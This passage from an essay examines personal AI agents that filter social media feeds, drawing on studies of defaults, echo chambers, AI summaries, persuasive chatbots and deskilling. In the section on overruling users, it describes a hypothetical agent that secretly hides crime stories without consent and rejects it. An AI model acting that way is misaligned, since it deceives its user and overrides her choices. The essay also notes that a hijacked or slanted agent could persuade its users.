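Lazar and colleagues argue, however, that clicks often come from impulse rather than considered preferences, and two studies offer good evidence that clicks don't always reflect what users want. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. In an audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that its engagement-based ranking amplified hostile political posts that made users feel worse, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them.

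But an instruction isn't necessarily a considered preference either. Someone might type "no politics" after one bad evening and then miss the news about a local election. Asking people what they want can also change their standards. In the experiment by Popowski and colleagues, people who were interviewed gave lower ratings than people who weren't, even to the feeds based on their first, unaided descriptions.

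An agent could treat both as evidence and leave the decision to its user. If the woman keeps reading the hidden posts, a platform would usually show her more outrage, but the agent could tell her after two weeks that she is still reading them and ask whether she wants to change the rule.

### Most people leave the settings alone

On Nextdoor, members could reveal filtered comments with a switch on each post. Grüning and Katsaros report that members used it in under 1% of the cases where it appeared. Members may have been content with the filter or may never have noticed the switch, but in either case they almost always saw only what Nextdoor's default showed them.

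Using a personal agent takes more than one click. Even among the volunteers who tried Bonsai, only four put a lot of effort into improving their feeds, while five made minimal edits and decided that more work wasn't worth it. Many people don't even keep such software installed. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension kept it for a week and completed at least one survey.

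Filters also go out of date. A rule written during a diet keeps hiding recipes after the diet ends, and a rule about the mayor is useless once she leaves office. Few users will remember to review their rules, so the agent would have to ask about them, perhaps with one or two questions a month. People seem to tolerate this kind of conversation well. In a study by Popowski and colleagues, participants who were interviewed rated their frustration at 3.4 on a scale that went up to 20, slightly lower than participants who wrote their second description alone. However, they were paid $11 for the session.

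If most users never edit their rules, whoever writes the default instructions will control most users' filters. A popular default could have much the same influence as a platform's ranking, although users could at least read and replace it.

### Will people build echo chambers?

One Bonsai user asked for trustworthy, neutral sources and added, "a bit of liberal bias is ok, but I don't want conservative outlets". Critics worry that millions of people will give instructions like this and stop seeing content from anyone they disagree with. In the fact-checking experiments described earlier, most people chose the chatbot that shared their politics, which gives this worry some support.

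Lazar and colleagues reply that people can already shut themselves off in this way and mostly don't. The evidence from Facebook is less reassuring, though it doesn't show that users are completely cut off from opposing views. Researchers working with Meta found that in 2020 the median American user got about half of their content from politically like-minded sources and about 15% from sources with opposing politics. When the researchers cut the like-minded share by about a third, users' political attitudes did not measurably change.

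Seeing more of the other side's views doesn't reliably reduce polarization. In a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, Republicans who followed an account that reposted liberal messages became more conservative. Ro'ee Levy later found that subscribing to news outlets from the other side slightly reduced hostility towards it. The harm from an echo chamber may therefore depend more on what the posts are like than on which side they come from.

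Today's feeds already select what people see, as defenders of personal filters also point out, but a written filter can be much stricter. The filter in the X trial and the stronger of the two on Nextdoor each cut views of the content they targeted by more than 90%, which is more thorough than anyone's scrolling habits. The advantage of a written rule is that its author has to face it, which can cause a discomfort that platforms never do. One person in the Bonsai study admitted to always creating an echo chamber anyway, but said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules".

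A rule that hides hostile posts is also different from a rule that hides opponents' posts. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw more hostile posts from their own side became colder towards the other side. A user who hides only the other side's insults would still see the posts that had this effect. An agent could point this out when someone writes such a rule, and offer to apply it to both sides.

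Some designs deliberately show users opposing views. Cheng and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a "devil's advocate" button that fetches good opposing arguments, a search tool that sorts posts by the position they take, and a summary of the perspectives missing from a user's recent reading. In the six-month trial, the algorithm that challenged stereotypes made people's experience worse and did not significantly reduce polarization by itself. Users might well switch off such an algorithm in their own agent. A button would avoid annoying them, but it would help only the people who press it.

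### Should an agent ever overrule its user?

Lazar suggests that an agent could be "modestly paternalistic" if it is open about doing so. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the user has agreed to.

Suppose a man with a gambling problem tells his agent to hide betting adverts and to wait a day before obeying any request to show them again. If he asks to see them at midnight, the agent refuses until the next midnight. It follows the wish he formed when calm rather than the one he has now. The refusal seems acceptable because he chose the rule, knows about it, and can end it by waiting a day.

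Suppose the woman's agent decides by itself that she reads too much about crime and hides half the crime stories without telling her. She did not agree to this and has no reason to look for it, even if it might make her feel better. A general request at installation, such as "look after my well-being", is too vague to count as consent. The agent's idea of what is good for her would also come largely from the company that trained the model, so that company's influence would replace the platform's.

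The agent could instead tell her that crime stories made up a third of her reading this month and ask if she wants fewer. This respects her judgement and takes her a few seconds. It could also add one good opposing article a week, as long as she has agreed and the agent marks the article as its own addition.

Users can delete the agent from any machine they control, so its restrictions can only delay them. This protects them from an overly restrictive agent, but it also lets someone with a gambling problem get around his own rule when he is tempted.

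### The agent's own influence

An agent that summarises posts, rather than only filtering them, replaces the original wording with its own. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of American news articles by Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The summaries were broadly accurate, and they contained less political bias and less negative emotion than the articles.

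Many users would like calmer news, but removing the anger from a report is also a way of framing it. If an agent summarised the sister's furious post about the hospital closure in the same even tone, the woman would learn that the hospital was closing but might not realise how upset her sister was.

Changing how news is framed can change what readers accept. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a language model rewrote partisan headlines to make them less biased. Conservatives became more receptive to the headlines without liberals becoming less receptive. According to the paper, this may not work for full articles, where readers could notice that a neutral headline doesn't match the text below it.

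Summaries can also push people towards a view. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, gave 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People's attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a summary at the top of the page had more effect than one in the middle. In several comparisons, people who trusted AI more were more affected. Someone who has chosen and configured their own agent will probably trust it more than a search engine, which could make them easier to influence.

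An agent that talks with its user could have a larger effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models told to persuade them. Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a written message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of those conversations remained.

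Three of their other findings matter for agents at home:

- Small models can be persuasive. After extra training, a model with 8 billion parameters shifted opinions by about 9 percentage points instead of 6, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024.
- Giving the model personal information about the user added less than one percentage point. Keeping that information private is worthwhile for other reasons, but it would do little to stop this kind of persuasion.
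- The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of apparent facts, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Newer models are probably even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now better than human experts at persuading people in text conversations. These experiments show what a model can do when told to persuade. A loyal agent would have no such instruction, so the results are best read as a measure of the damage a hijacked or slanted agent could do. A simple precaution is to have the agent link to the original of everything it summarises, and to ask it for the case against its own conclusion before any important decision.

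Users may also lose skills they stop practising. In a small 2025 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 67 people judge over a month whether news items were real or fake. People were about 21% more accurate when they discussed the items with an AI system, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by about 15%. A larger experiment with nearly a thousand school pupils in Turkey found a similar pattern in mathematics. Pupils who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% worse in a later exam than those who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

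Nobody seems to have tested whether people who use a filter become worse at spotting manipulation. If they do, they would be more vulnerable where the filter doesn't work, such as in a phone app or a conversation with a salesman. An agent could reduce this risk by sometimes asking its user to judge a suspicious post first, though many people would find that tiresome.

### Who would be left out?

A tool like this can exclude many of the people who try to use it. On one of the two survey sites that Piccardi and colleagues used, 4,293 people started the screening task, but only 1,753 managed to install the extension and open X. Most of the others had an unsupported browser or device, such as a phone. Everyone who started had signed up for paid research and had instructions to follow, so the general public would probably do worse.

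Phones are the main obstacle, because outside filters mostly can't change the feed inside a phone app. According to the Pew Research Center, about 15% of American adults have a smartphone but no broadband at home, and the share is higher among people with low incomes. Many of them also have older phones that can't run a good local model. Far more people can't afford the computers needed for heavy fact-checking at home.

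Skill and language matter too. Most of Bonsai's testers were academics, and Popowski and colleagues recruited only native English speakers. The second Nextdoor trial could filter only English posts. A spoken interview could help people who find writing difficult, but there is little evidence on how well any of this works in other languages or for people who rarely use computers.

People without a filter may be the ones who need protection most. Scammers and payday lenders look for customers who are short of money or unsure of the technology, and they would have more reason to target them if everyone else had a filter. A library, charity or consumer group could set up agents for people who can't do it themselves, or offer tested instructions that work on an ordinary phone. That organisation would then choose what many people never see, so it would need to publish its rules and make them easy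 to change.
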